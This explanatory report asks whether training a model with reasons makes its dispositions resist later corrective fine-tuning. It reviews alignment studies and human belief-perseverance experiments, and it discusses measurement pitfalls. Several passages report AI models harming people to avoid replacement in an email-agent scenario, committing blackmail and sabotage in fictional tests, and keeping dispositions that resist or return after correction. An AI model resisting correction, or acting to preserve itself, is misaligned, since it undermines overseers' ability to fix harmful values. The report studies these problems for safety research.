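# Can explicit reasoning entrench a model's dispositions against later correction?

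## What entrenchment would mean for a trained model

Developers train a language model in stages, and this training gives it dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act, prefer or judge in a certain way across situations. Some dispositions are unwanted, so developers train the model further to remove or reverse them, which is called corrective fine-tuning. A disposition is entrenched if it resists this correction more than an equally strong disposition does in a comparison model.

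Two copies of a model might share the bad habit of telling users that a weak business plan is sound. One learned it only from examples of flattering answers. The other was trained on the same answers with reasons for them, such as that early encouragement keeps founders working and that criticism seldom changes a plan. If a developer then trains both on the same 2,000 frank answers and the copy trained with reasons keeps flattering for longer, the reasons may be the cause. This suspicion comes from psychology, where people who had explained why a taste for risk should help or hinder a firefighter kept more of that belief than others did after learning that the evidence was invented. A neural network may not behave the same way, and testing whether it does requires a definition of resistance to correction.

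This report covers resistance to correction that arises as an unintended by-product of ordinary training. It excludes studies of models that researchers trained to hide their behaviour or resist oversight, so its conclusion does not apply to such models.

### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, and adjust its weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) a little better. This produces a base model, which writes fluently and has broad knowledge but has no settled role as an assistant.

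The next stage, midtraining, has two meanings. In industry, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it means continued pretraining on some 100 to 500 billion tokens of curated mathematics, science and code to prepare the model for later stages. Alignment researchers use the word for training on a much smaller scale. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents, totaling 41 million tokens in one set of experiments, that discuss a constitution, which is a document stating how a model should behave, sometimes with reasons. The second meaning is the relevant one here because such documents can teach a model reasons for its behavior before it has learned to act as an assistant.

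In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. Training minimises the average of −log p(y | x) over the examples, where x is a prompt and y is the supplied answer. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities more than adding new ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

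SFT can train a flattering model on frank answers it would almost never write, while RL can only reward frank answers the model produces itself. If the model flatters in 95 answers out of 100, there are five frank ones to reward; if it flatters in 80, there are twenty. A strong habit may therefore seem resistant to correction under RL only because the model produces fewer answers that the grader can reward.

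A single experiment can include most of these stages. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) started with OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-20b. They trained it on synthetic documents about a constitution, as in midtraining, although the model was already a finished assistant. They then used SFT on answers consistent with the constitution, followed by RL in which another model graded each answer against the constitution. Finally, they used what they call opposing RL, which rewards the model for breaking a rule it had earlier learned to follow.

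A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before its final answer. Most current models will write one on request. Developers have trained a reasoning-trained model, such as gpt-oss-20b, to write a long one by default, usually through RL. Much of that training has used problems with checkable answers, but *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) extended it to general conversation, where habits like flattery show. The grader doesn't have to see the chain of thought. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately kept it out of the reward, so any change in their model's reasoning during RL came about because that reasoning accompanied answers that scored well.

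### Three things called explicit reasoning

Researchers use "reasoning" for at least three things, and a study often varies only one of them.

Training text can include reasons for a model's preferences. Li and colleagues wrote two constitutions that prescribed the same cheese preferences, one because the favoured cheeses are affordable and the other because they are American. They turned each constitution into synthetic documents and trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on each set. They then gave both copies identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences. On questions about art, transport and fashion, the copy trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper things, while the copy trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese data fitted both reasons equally well, so the difference must have come from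 the documents.

Reasons can also form part of an answer. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned a small model to put its final answers to maths problems in a box. Trained on the examples alone, the model boxed about 10% of its answers to non-maths questions. When every training answer opened with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed about 95%, although a neutral sentence in the same place produced a good part of the rise. A model that has just written such a sentence tends to continue in line with it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues also use "reasoning" in this sense in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), when they describe training Anthropic's Claude models to give ethical advice. They had switched off the separate thinking mode for that data, and the reasoning was the explanation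 a user would read.

The remaining sense is the chain of thought, which a model writes anew for each prompt, whether or not the reasons in it appeared in any training text.

Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others, because the reasons are in a different place in each case. Reasons from documents persist, if at all, in the weights, and frank answers about business plans may never mention them. Reasons inside answers are part of the text that corrective SFT replaces, so a frank answer with a frank explanation counters both the flattery and the reasons given for it. A chain of thought exists only while the model runs. A developer who corrects only the final answers may find that the old reasoning remains, or that new reasoning has appeared that fits the new answers.

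Experiments also show a difference between these senses. Li and colleagues placed models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Two 32-billion-parameter models were less prone to such harm after midtraining on documents followed by SFT on plain answers than after SFT alone on answers with chains of thought. The comparison concerns how widely good behaviour generalises, not how well it withstands removal, but it shows that a result about documents can't be assumed to hold for chains of thought.

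### Three ways to measure resistance

Earlier studies have measured related properties. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguished "resistance", a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs, from "rebound", the tendency of more deeply aligned models to return to that distribution faster when fine-tuned in the opposite direction. They traced both to the volume of pretraining data, and their comparison did not involve reasons. *Believe It or Not* (2025) assessed the generality, robustness and internal representations of isolated facts that researchers had implanted in models. For a disposition, which is a way of acting, a developer would want to know how much correction is needed, how far the correction spreads, and whether the disposition returns.

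The **amount** of correction is the number of examples or training steps needed to reduce the unwanted behaviour to a target rate, such as flattery in 5% of answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after narrow training on bad data such as insecure code. Training on a few hundred benign examples restored the models' normal behaviour. This is evidence against strong resistance, but it doesn't show whether reasons affect resistance, because that would require comparing matched models with and without reasons.

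The length of training matters as much as the target. Khursheed and colleagues used opposing RL to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the models with constitution training gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b. After 120 steps, the rates were about level. The disposition being tested here was a good one, but resistance in a bad one can be measured the same way. An experimenter who measured only at 120 steps would have missed the resistance visible at 60. Experimenters therefore need to measure the whole curve or fix a target rate in advance.

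A correction **spreads** if it carries over to situations absent from the corrective data. If the developer of the flattering model corrected it using business plans, they would check how it responds to a poor essay or a doubtful self-diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues found poor spread when they tried to stop Claude models from committing blackmail and sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training on scenarios built like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a near-zero blackmail rate this way, but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Poor spread can come from narrow corrective data as easily as from a disposition that resists correction, so it points to entrenchment only if the correction spreads further in a comparison model trained on the same data.

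**Return.** A disposition returns if it reappears under later training that has nothing to do with it. De la Fuente and Conmy ran this test on a good behaviour, which they tried to wash out. They took two versions of the model Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had trained to behave well in the email-agent scenarios, one with midtraining beforehand and one without. They then continued training each on generic questions with answers that Qwen3-32B itself had written, and expressed the damage as a share of what the original training had gained:

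share lost = (misbehaviour now − misbehaviour after alignment training) / (misbehaviour of the base model − misbehaviour after alignment training)

At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the gain, and the midtrained version 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. The midtrained version had also gone through an extra stage of training, so we can't attribute the gap to reasons alone. The reverse test, for a bad disposition, is to correct it, continue training on unrelated data, and measure how much of the correction disappears.

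How rarely a behaviour appears straight after correction is a poor guide to whether it will return. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that lacked half of the grammar's rules. The networks soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps. The difference depends on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. After t steps, a consistent push has moved the weights in proportion to ηt, while random jitter has moved them only in proportion to η√t. Moving the weights a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η for the push and 1/η² for jitter. The networks' output changed on the first timescale and their representations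 on the second, so at a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing a behaviour takes ten times as many steps and erasing the representations behind it takes a hundred times as many.

The same researchers trained a network on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. When they reintroduced French before its representations had decayed, the network recovered it immediately. Most of these networks were small and all the fine-tuning was supervised, so we don't know how long representations would outlast the behavior in a large model trained with RL. A short corrective run could well end before they decay.

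Later training data that is unrelated in topic may still be related in form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models from which researchers had removed certain information recovered it after fine-tuning on harmless sentences with the same form as that information but different subjects, and did not recover it after fine-tuning on sentences about the same subjects in another form. A test for whether a disposition returns could miss this effect if it varies only the topic of the later data.

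### Why initial strength has to match

Amount, spread and return all compare two models, and the comparison is misleading if one started with a stronger disposition. Suppose model A learned to flatter from examples alone and flatters in 80% of test answers, while model B also learned reasons and flatters in 95%. The same corrective training lowers both rates by 40 percentage points, to 40% for A and 55% for B.

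| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before correction | 80% | 95% |
| Rate after correction | 40% | 55% |
| Percentage points lost | 40 | 40 |
| Share of the original rate kept | 40/80 = 50% | 55/95 = 58% |
| Odds before | 0.80/0.20 = 4 | 0.95/0.05 = 19 |
| Odds after | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 | 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.386 − (−0.405) = 1.79 | 2.944 − 0.201 = 2.74 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the three measures compare the models differently. The two models tie in percentage points. B looks entrenched by the share kept, but it looks easier to correct than A in log-odds because it has moved further. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that a behaviour occurs divided by the chance that it does not.

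Psychologists ran into this when they compared rates of forgetting. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that "forgetting is faster" is a claim about memory, but the data are probabilities of a correct response, and nobody had specified how memory maps on to those probabilities. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, worked through a case much like the table above, in which two groups start at different levels of recall and lose equal amounts. Using an S-shaped curve to convert recall into information stored shows that the group that learned more also lost more information. Wagenmakers and colleagues also borrowed an example from Loftus, in which speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes over 100 km, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14.

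Language models give us at least one good reason to look at log-odds. A model computes a score for each possible next token, a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities, and training changes the probabilities by changing the scores. When there are two options, a small push Δz on one option's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)Δz. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derived a factor of the same form for whole answers, which applies at each point in the text. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 for A, at 80%, and 0.0475 for B, at 95%, so the same push initially moves A's rate more than three times as fast as B's.

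Correction divided A's odds by six. If it had done the same to B, B's odds would have fallen from 19 to 3.17, and its rate from 95% to 76%. Anyone comparing the percentages would see that B lost 19 points and A lost 40, and would conclude that the reasons had entrenched the habit, although the two models had responded identically. Comparing how much training each model needs is misleading for the same reason. To reach a rate of 10%, A's odds have to fall by a factor of 36 and B's by a factor of 171, so B needs more training even if each step reduces both models' odds by the same factor.

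Log-odds are not the true scale either, because a test rate pools many prompts. A model that always flatters about business and never about poetry can have the same 80% flattery rate as one that flatters 80% of the time on every topic, but the two would respond to training differently. The log-odds of a pooled rate can therefore be used to check a conclusion, but not to establish one alone.

Starting A and B at the same level removes the difficulty. If B then ends higher, it has moved less in points, shares, log-odds and any other scale that preserves order. The same is true if B starts lower and ends higher. Loftus's rule is that when the mapping is unknown, an interaction is safe to interpret only if the two lines cross or touch. In the table, B both starts and ends higher, so the results don't support a claim about entrenchment in either direction.

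To match models in their experiments, Huang and colleagues trained them toward a behaviour, trained them back again, and picked the checkpoints (saved states of the model) with scores closest to the original baseline. They then measured how fast the behaviour came back. Where matching is impractical, researchers usually use a statistical adjustment instead. *When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently* (2026) uses one to study forgetting in models, because a training route "that learned more has more to lose". The adjustment assumes a straight-line relation between how much a model learned and how much it forgot, so it is still subject to the problem of scale.

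Two models can show a behaviour at the same rate but differ in how strongly they are disposed to it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models that started from matched scores regained the old behaviour faster the longer they had originally trained on it. Text with reasons is usually longer than text without, so a model trained on reasons may resist correction because it had more training, and the comparison model needs an equal amount of other text. Differences in strength are also hard to detect when rates are near 100%. A test of 100 prompts can hardly separate a habit at 99% from one at 99.9%, even though their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

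Some or all of the delay that Khursheed and colleagues observed may reflect where the models started rather than how readily they changed. Before opposing RL, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of the requests in maths form, and the models with constitution training gave fewer. In 60 steps, gpt-oss-20b's rate rose from 8% to 82%, an increase of 3.96 in log-odds. A model that stood at 60% after the same 60 steps had moved just as far if it began at 2.8%, and further if it began lower.

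## Human experiments on explaining a belief and then losing the evidence

In a standard experiment on what remains of a belief once its evidence is gone, psychologists give people invented evidence, let them form a belief, and then debrief them by telling them the evidence was invented. If the belief outlasts the debriefing, psychologists call this belief perseverance. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) pointed out in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that most people would agree a belief should return to where it started if all the evidence behind it turns out to be fictitious. In everyday arguments, by contrast, nobody can say exactly how much a person should change their belief.

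### False scores on a suicide-note test

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, used this method in two experiments with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters gave them false scores, choosing at random whether to tell each participant that she had done better than the average student, worse, or about as well (Greenspan and Loftus, 2022). They later told some participants that the score had nothing to do with their answers.

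The participants understood and accepted the debriefing, but those who had seemed to succeed still rated their ability higher than those who had seemed to fail, and expected to do better in future. In the second experiment, observers who watched the apparent success or failure and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impression of the participant's ability. Hurt pride can't be the whole explanation, because the observers had no stake in the score.

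Participants in these experiments did not have to explain the scores, although some may have done so privately. A student told that she had failed might have remembered misjudging a friend, and that memory would still be accurate after the experimenter withdrew the score.

Some of the perseverance may also come from what the debriefing left out. A participant who learns that her score was random can still believe that the test measures something real and that she found it easy or hard. McFarland and colleagues (2007) found that the effect survived the usual debriefing but disappeared when they also told participants that the test was bogus. Miketta and Friese (2019) found that the effects of false failure feedback could outlast a debriefing. Research on whether debriefing fully undoes a deception is still limited, according to Greenspan and Loftus, even though the ethics of deceiving participants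 depends on it.

### Two invented firefighters

Anderson and colleagues wanted to know whether writing an explanation makes a belief more persistent. They chose the question of whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, which had little personal importance to students.

In Experiment 1, most of the 70 Stanford undergraduates received a booklet describing one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. It gave details such as age and hobbies, along with each man's answers to five items from a "Risky-Conservative Choice Test". Each item posed a dilemma with a risky and a cautious option, and the firefighter answered with a short paragraph giving his choice and his reasons. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker in half the booklets and the cautious one in the other half. These students looked for the relationship between risk-taking and success, reported what they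 found, and wrote a one-page explanation of it.

Two-thirds of these students then read in a debriefing that the experimenters had invented the information to suggest a relationship, had given other students the opposite pattern, and did not know the true relationship. The experimenters also urged them to disregard the fictitious information and answer the remaining questions from their personal beliefs. A separate control group answered the same questions without learning which firefighter had succeeded.

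Students then completed three measures anonymously. For criterion validity, they estimated the percentage of risky choices made on the test by successful firefighters and by unsuccessful ones. The score was the first percentage minus the second, so it could run from 100 (risk-taking goes with success) to −100 (caution goes with success). The measure of new items used the same subtraction for five unfamiliar dilemmas. For new cases, students saw one test answer from each of four trainees and predicted whether each trainee would succeed or fail. Each prediction scored +1 if it fitted "risk helps" and −1 if it fitted "risk hurts", so the total could run from 4 to −4.

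Perseverance is measured by the gap between the students who saw opposite cases. Without debriefing, the gap was 66.0 points on criterion validity, 3.4 on new cases and 52.7 on new items. With debriefing, it was 37.3, 2.4 and 37.2. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the beliefs had survived "virtually intact", since the decrease was not statistically significant (F = 1.59; the F-ratio compares variation between groups with variation inside them). That description is generous, because the gap shrank by between 29% and 43%, and with only 10 or 20 people in each group, a real decrease of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

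The debriefed students who had read that caution helps gave an average criterion validity of −1.3, close to expecting no relationship. This still counts as perseverance because the control group averaged 25.5, leaning toward the opposite relationship.

Some students explained the relationship by giving a general cause, for example that a firefighter must accept danger to save lives, or that impulsive people get themselves and others killed. Others only restated the pattern, writing that the better firefighter had chosen more of the risky options. Students who gave a general cause kept more of their belief after debriefing. Restating the pattern took as much time and effort but did not seem to make the belief more persistent. However, the students chose which kind of explanation to write, and those who already found the relationship plausible would have thought of a cause more easily.

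### How much of the belief survived

Experiment 2 varied whether students wrote an explanation. Anderson and colleagues analysed data from 60 students, ten in each of six groups. All of them read the firefighter cases; half saw one pattern and half saw the other. One-third wrote an explanation and then read the debriefing, one-third only read the debriefing, and one-third did neither. This time the debriefing stated that the experimenters had made up both the firefighters' success and their test answers.

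The table gives the gap between the two belief groups and, in brackets, its share of the gap among students who had no debriefing.

| Measure | No explanation, no debriefing | Explanation, then debriefing | Debriefing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion validity | 111.4 | 74.3 (67%) | 53.5 (48%) |
| New cases | 5.2 | 3.8 (73%) | 0.8 (15%) |
| New items | 80.6 | 67.6 (84%) | 36.0 (45%) |

More of the gap remained with an explanation on every measure. The main statistical tests used a composite, which puts the three measures on a common scale and adds them. Anderson and colleagues plotted the composite without tabulating it, but the relative sizes of the gaps follow from their F-ratios. With n people in each cell and a variance of s² inside the cells, a gap g between two cells gives

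F = ng² / 2s²

so the gap is proportional to the square root of F. The F-ratios were 125.76 without debriefing, 69.74 with explanation and debriefing, and 19.24 with debriefing alone. The share of the composite gap that survived was therefore √(69.74/125.76) = 74% with an explanation and √(19.24/125.76) = 39% without one.

The 35-point difference between those shares is the effect of explaining. The corresponding interaction was significant (F = 7.86, p < .01), but ten people per cell are too few to estimate the effect's size precisely. Even if we treat the gap without debriefing as exact, a 95% interval runs from about 10 to about 61 points. The interaction was not significant for criterion validity alone (F = 1.71).

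Most of the effect of explaining also came from the students who had read that caution helps. After debriefing, those who had written an explanation scored −35.3 on criterion validity, and those who had not scored −14.0. Among students who had read that risk helps, the scores were 39.0 and 39.5. On the other two measures, the caution group accounted for about two-thirds or more of the effect. The control group in Experiment 1 had expected risk-takers to do better, so writing an explanation may matter most for a belief that people would not otherwise hold. Experiment 2 had no control group of its own, and the number of students in each condition was too small to settle this.

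Beliefs also persisted without any explanation task, so perseverance does not require a written explanation. The 39% that survived among non-explainers was well above zero on the composite, but not significantly above zero on new cases alone. The non-explainers may have thought of causes silently. If so, the experiment compared written explanations with unprompted ones and underestimated the effect of explaining.

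The correlation between general causes and persistence was weaker than in Experiment 1. It was in the same direction but was not significant among the 20 students who wrote explanations. The average correlation across the two experiments was .44.

### The group that Experiment 2 lacked

No group in Experiment 2 wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing. The starting gap of 80.6 points on new items therefore comes from people who had written no explanation, and the explainers may have held a stronger belief by the time they read the debriefing. This is again the problem of unequal initial strength, and it leaves three possible interpretations of the result, each of which predicts a different gap for the missing group.

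| Reading | How debriefing affects the belief | Predicted gap before debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation shielded the belief | It removes less from explainers | 80.6 |
| The explanation gave the belief a second support | It removes the same 44.6 points from everyone and leaves the second support alone | 67.6 + 44.6 = 112.2 |
| The explanation only strengthened the belief | It leaves everyone with the same 45% | 67.6 / 0.447 = 151 |

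If explaining the belief only strengthened it, the explanation did not entrench it, because non-explainers who were equally convinced before the debriefing would have kept just as much of the belief. Explaining could entrench the belief if it gave explainers a second reason to hold it that the debriefing did not address. They could then keep more of the belief than equally convinced people who relied on the cases alone.

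Experiment 1 allows a rough check because it included explainers who were not debriefed. By the same arithmetic on its F-ratios, adjusted for the larger debriefed groups, debriefed explainers kept about 66% of the composite gap found among explainers who were not debriefed. That is still well above the 39% for non-explainers in Experiment 2. But the two experiments used different students, and the debriefing in Experiment 1 withdrew only part of the information, either the men's success or their test answers. A weaker debriefing alone could have left more of the belief in place.

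There is good evidence that explaining a claim can create belief in it without any data. *Belief perseverance, biased assimilation, and covariation detection* (Anderson and Kellam, 1992) used a hypothetical explanation task to give people initial beliefs about risk-taking and firefighting. Earlier work by Ross and others had shown that explaining how an event might happen in a person's life makes it seem more likely. The students in the 1980 experiment probably became more convinced as they wrote, which counts against the idea that explaining only protects an existing belief from correction.

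In *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, Davies (1997) had some participants write their own explanation of an outcome and others read one that the experimenter provided. After Davies discredited the outcome, those who had written their own explanation kept more of the belief. The two groups did not differ in this way when Davies did not discredit the outcome, so the extra persistence did not come only from a stronger belief beforehand. Because both groups had an explanation, the result doesn't show how strongly people would have believed without one.

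These findings best fit the idea that an explanation gives a belief a second support, separate from the cases. An explanation could then both raise belief at the outset and preserve more of it after the cases are withdrawn. A direct test would need the missing group and more than ten participants per cell.

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found the same association in later research on misinformation, combining 52 samples with 6,878 people in all. Misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations after a correction. The effect was larger, and the correction weaker, when audiences had generated reasons supporting the misinformation. This comparison is across studies that also differed in other ways, so it supports the 1980 result but does not replicate it.

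### Why an explanation might outlive its evidence

Anderson and colleagues proposed that people keep the belief because they keep the explanation. People build a causal explanation to fit the evidence, but the explanation soon stops depending on it. Their example is a scientist who has worked out why early humans would have settled in a certain region. The fossils that prompted the theory turn out to be worthless, but the reasons for settling there, such as water or shelter, still hold, so the scientist still thinks settlement was likely. Similarly, a student who has pictured a cautious firefighter standing by while people die doesn't need the two invented cases to keep believing that risk-takers do better.

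The proposal also requires assuming that debriefing does not lead people to explain the opposite relationship. Anderson and colleagues thought this reasonable, because people tend to look for explanations when something noticeable or unexpected happens, and a debriefing only removes evidence.

The researchers also considered two objections to their results. One was that the students might not have understood or believed the debriefing, but in interviews afterwards all of them could describe it accurately and none expressed doubt about it. They thought that the relationship they had studied was the true one, and several worried that the students given the opposite cases would find theirs implausible. The other objection was that the students wanted to be consistent with the relationship they had reported on a rating scale before the debriefing. But that scale had asked only about the two cases,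 and an earlier study with the same materials had found perseverance without it.

In *The Transparency of Denial*, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) told some participants before a test that their score would be false. The score still affected how these participants judged their own ability, as it does when people learn of the deception afterwards. This is a more serious difficulty because people have little reason to explain a score they already know is false. Perseverance may therefore require only that a person has taken in a claim, even one labelled as false from the start. This could account for the 39% that survived among Anderson and colleagues' non-explainers, but it doesn't explain why writing an explanation preserved another 35 points.

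Feelings can also persist after their basis is discredited. In *Affective Perseverance*, Sherman and Kim (2002) taught people that certain Chinese characters had pleasant or unpleasant English meanings, then told them the meanings were wrong. People's likes and dislikes remained. They had very little from which to build a causal explanation, so a preference can apparently outlast its basis without one. Persisting feelings are less likely to explain the firefighting results, because participants gave estimates and predictions rather than saying what they liked.

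Two further accounts come from research on corrected news reports. In the standard experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and then read that there were no such liquids. They still mention the liquids when asked what could have caused the explosions. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes the competing accounts. On the selective-retrieval view, people remember the original claim but fail to recall the correction when they answer. On the model-updating view, they remember the correction but cannot fit it into their existing picture of events unless they have another cause to replace the old one.

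Model updating is close to the causal account, because in both, people keep a story that still makes sense of things. Selective retrieval fits the firefighter study poorly, because the students had read the debriefing only minutes earlier and could describe it when asked.

In a second experiment, Davies found that belief persisted more among participants who wrote their own explanations than among those who were given one, even though participants judged the provided explanations to be better. This suggests that the effect isn't due to people finding their own explanations better. Davies found the same effect in a third experiment, which used hypothetical outcomes. Participants in that experiment could also produce fewer reasons against the outcome after writing an explanation than after reading one.

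These results count against the simplest form of the causal account. A good explanation implies the outcome whoever wrote it, so if that implication alone preserved belief, the better explanations should have preserved more of it. Davies discussed several reasons why writing an explanation might preserve more belief than reading one. People relate what they write to more of what they already know, they remember their own words better than words they have read, and bringing some reasons to mind makes others harder to retrieve. The last of these fits the shortage of contrary reasons particularly well.

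Reading a supplied explanation is roughly like supervised fine-tuning, and writing one is roughly like reinforcement learning. Davies's findings would therefore suggest looking for more entrenchment after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but they depend on features of human memory that a network may lack.

### When keeping the belief is reasonable

Anderson and colleagues accepted that keeping a belief after losing some of the evidence for it can be rational. People should not abandon a theory supported by several sources just because one source fails, and someone who changed their mind at every challenge would do worse than someone who stuck with theories that had worked. In the firefighter study, the invented cases might have reminded a student of a real fire in which hesitation led to deaths, or shown them a causal mechanism they had underrated. Withdrawing the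 cases does not discredit the memory or the mechanism, so some of the change in belief should remain.

They reply to this defence that the same procedure produced opposite beliefs with equal ease. Risk-taking can't be both more helpful and more harmful than the students first thought, so at least one group's belief had become less accurate and stayed that way.

This shows that the procedure misleads people, but it doesn't identify a mistake in any one student's reasoning. The mistake is probably in how the student gathered reasons. A student who has written a page explaining why caution helps has looked for reasons on only one side. The debriefing told students that chance had decided which side, and a careful reasoner would respond by discounting those reasons or looking for some on the other side. In Davies's experiments, people who had just written an explanation were less able to find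 reasons on the other side.

### What weakens a belief that has outlived its evidence

If people keep a belief because they have reasons on only one side, giving them reasons on the other side should help. Anderson and colleagues suggested having people think of possible reasons for both relationships before seeing any evidence (inoculation), or explain the opposite relationship after the debriefing (counterexplanation). Anderson (1982) tested both methods in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, and both reduced perseverance.

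In *Effects of Explanation and Counterexplanation on the Development and Use of Social Theories*, Anderson and Sechler (1986) asked people to explain why a relationship might hold, without giving them any evidence for it. This made people believe in the relationship more, and explaining the opposite relationship counteracted the shift.

Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, suggest a more general hypothesis that connects these results, which is that a person's belief may depend on how easily arguments for each side come to mind. On this hypothesis, writing an explanation makes arguments for one side easier to recall, counter-explanation does the same for the other side, and a debriefing about the evidence does neither. The hypothesis would also predict Davies's finding that explainers produced fewer contrary reasons.

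However, counter-explanation may not remove the original explanation. If explaining either side moves belief towards that side, a person who has explained both could end up near the middle with both explanations intact. Their answers would look corrected, but the old belief might return if something reminded them of the first explanation. Testing this would require reminding people of one side later and then measuring their beliefs again.

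Ross and colleagues had already tried another remedy, which they called process debriefing. The experimenter told participants that the score was false and also discussed how a false impression can survive such news. This generally eliminated participants' mistaken views of themselves, perhaps by making them suspicious of reasons that still felt convincing. *Enhancing misinformation correction* covers new versions of two similar methods, as well as a combination of them. Awareness training teaches people about the bias, and counter-speech argues against the retracted claim.

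Telling people where the false information came from seems to do much less. Connor Desai and Reimers showed 365 people a report of the warehouse fire as a series of 12 social media posts. One group saw no correction, another saw a plain correction, and two more saw a correction that attributed the false claim to either a lie or an honest error. They found no evidence that either explanation made the correction more effective, and a second experiment gave the same result. The firefighter debriefing similarly explained in full how the invented cases came about, but it gave no reason to think the opposite relationship might be true.

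Corrections work better when they explain why the claim itself is wrong. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and that they work best when they give a detailed reason. In a release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who worked on the meta-analysis with Chan, calls a bare denial or a brief explanation "largely ineffective".

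### When explaining helps people change their minds

In all of these studies of perseverance, people explained a claim that later turned out to be baseless. Explaining can have the opposite effect when people explain evidence against what they believe. In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, Williams, Walker and Lombrozo asked 275 adults to work out how a university ranks students who took different courses. Each person studied five ranked pairs for 90 seconds apiece. Half the participants typed an explanation of each ranking, while the others typed whatever thoughts they had, so both groups spent the same time and put something into words.

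The correct rule was to count how many average deviations a student's grade lay above the class mean. Most people begin with a simpler rule, such as ranking the higher grade first. One of the five pairs contradicted the simple rules in one version of the task, and four did in the other.

With four contradictory pairs, people who explained learned more of the correct rule than those who wrote down their thoughts (t = 2.44, p < .05). With one contradictory pair, explainers tended to learn less, but the difference was not significant (t = 1.13, p = .26). They may have explained the exception away, for instance as a clerical error. Seeing four contradictions instead of one helped the explainers but had no significant effect on people who only wrote down their thoughts.

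Corrective fine-tuning is closer to this experiment than to the firefighter study. A developer who trains a flattering model on 2,000 frank answers adds examples that contradict the habit but doesn't withdraw the ones that taught it, whereas a debriefing withdraws the original evidence. If the human results carry over to models at all, including reasons with the original flattering examples might make the habit harder to remove, and including reasons with the frank answers might make it easier.

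## The case that reasons make a disposition harder to remove

Reasons may make a disposition harder to remove because one reason can support the same behavior in many situations. If a model praises weak business plans because it has learned that criticism seldom changes anything, the same reason supports praising a weak essay or a doubtful self-diagnosis. A developer who notices the flattery about business plans will probably train the model on frank answers about business plans. Even 2,000 such answers would include no essays or diagnoses, and they may never contradict the idea that criticism is useless. The model can then keep flattering on other topics. Once the corrective training stops, that idea could also bring back the flattery about business plans, much as an explanation helped sustain a belief in the firefighter study after the cases supporting it were discredited.

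The argument holds only if reasons spread a disposition across situations, corrective examples miss most of those situations, and the reasons that remain can restore the behaviour. Different researchers support different parts of it, and most hope to make good values last. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that values imposed from outside are likely to be brittle, while values that someone has understood, examined and endorsed are more robust. They therefore try to explain the rules they want Claude to follow.

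This is Askell and Carlsmith's judgement, not an experimental result, and they seem to be thinking more of pressure and rationalisation than of fine-tuning. They also want people to be able to correct Claude, because any version could turn out to have harmful values. If explaining values does make them more robust, it would also make a harmful value harder to correct whenever the explanation supported it.

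### How far a reason carries a disposition

The claim about spread has the best support. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment showed that the reason given for a preference can determine how the preference extends to transport and fashion. Askell and Carlsmith expect something similar even when nobody states a reason. They give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. They worry that the model would come to treat protecting itself as more important than meeting the person's needs, and would carry that attitude into other conversations.

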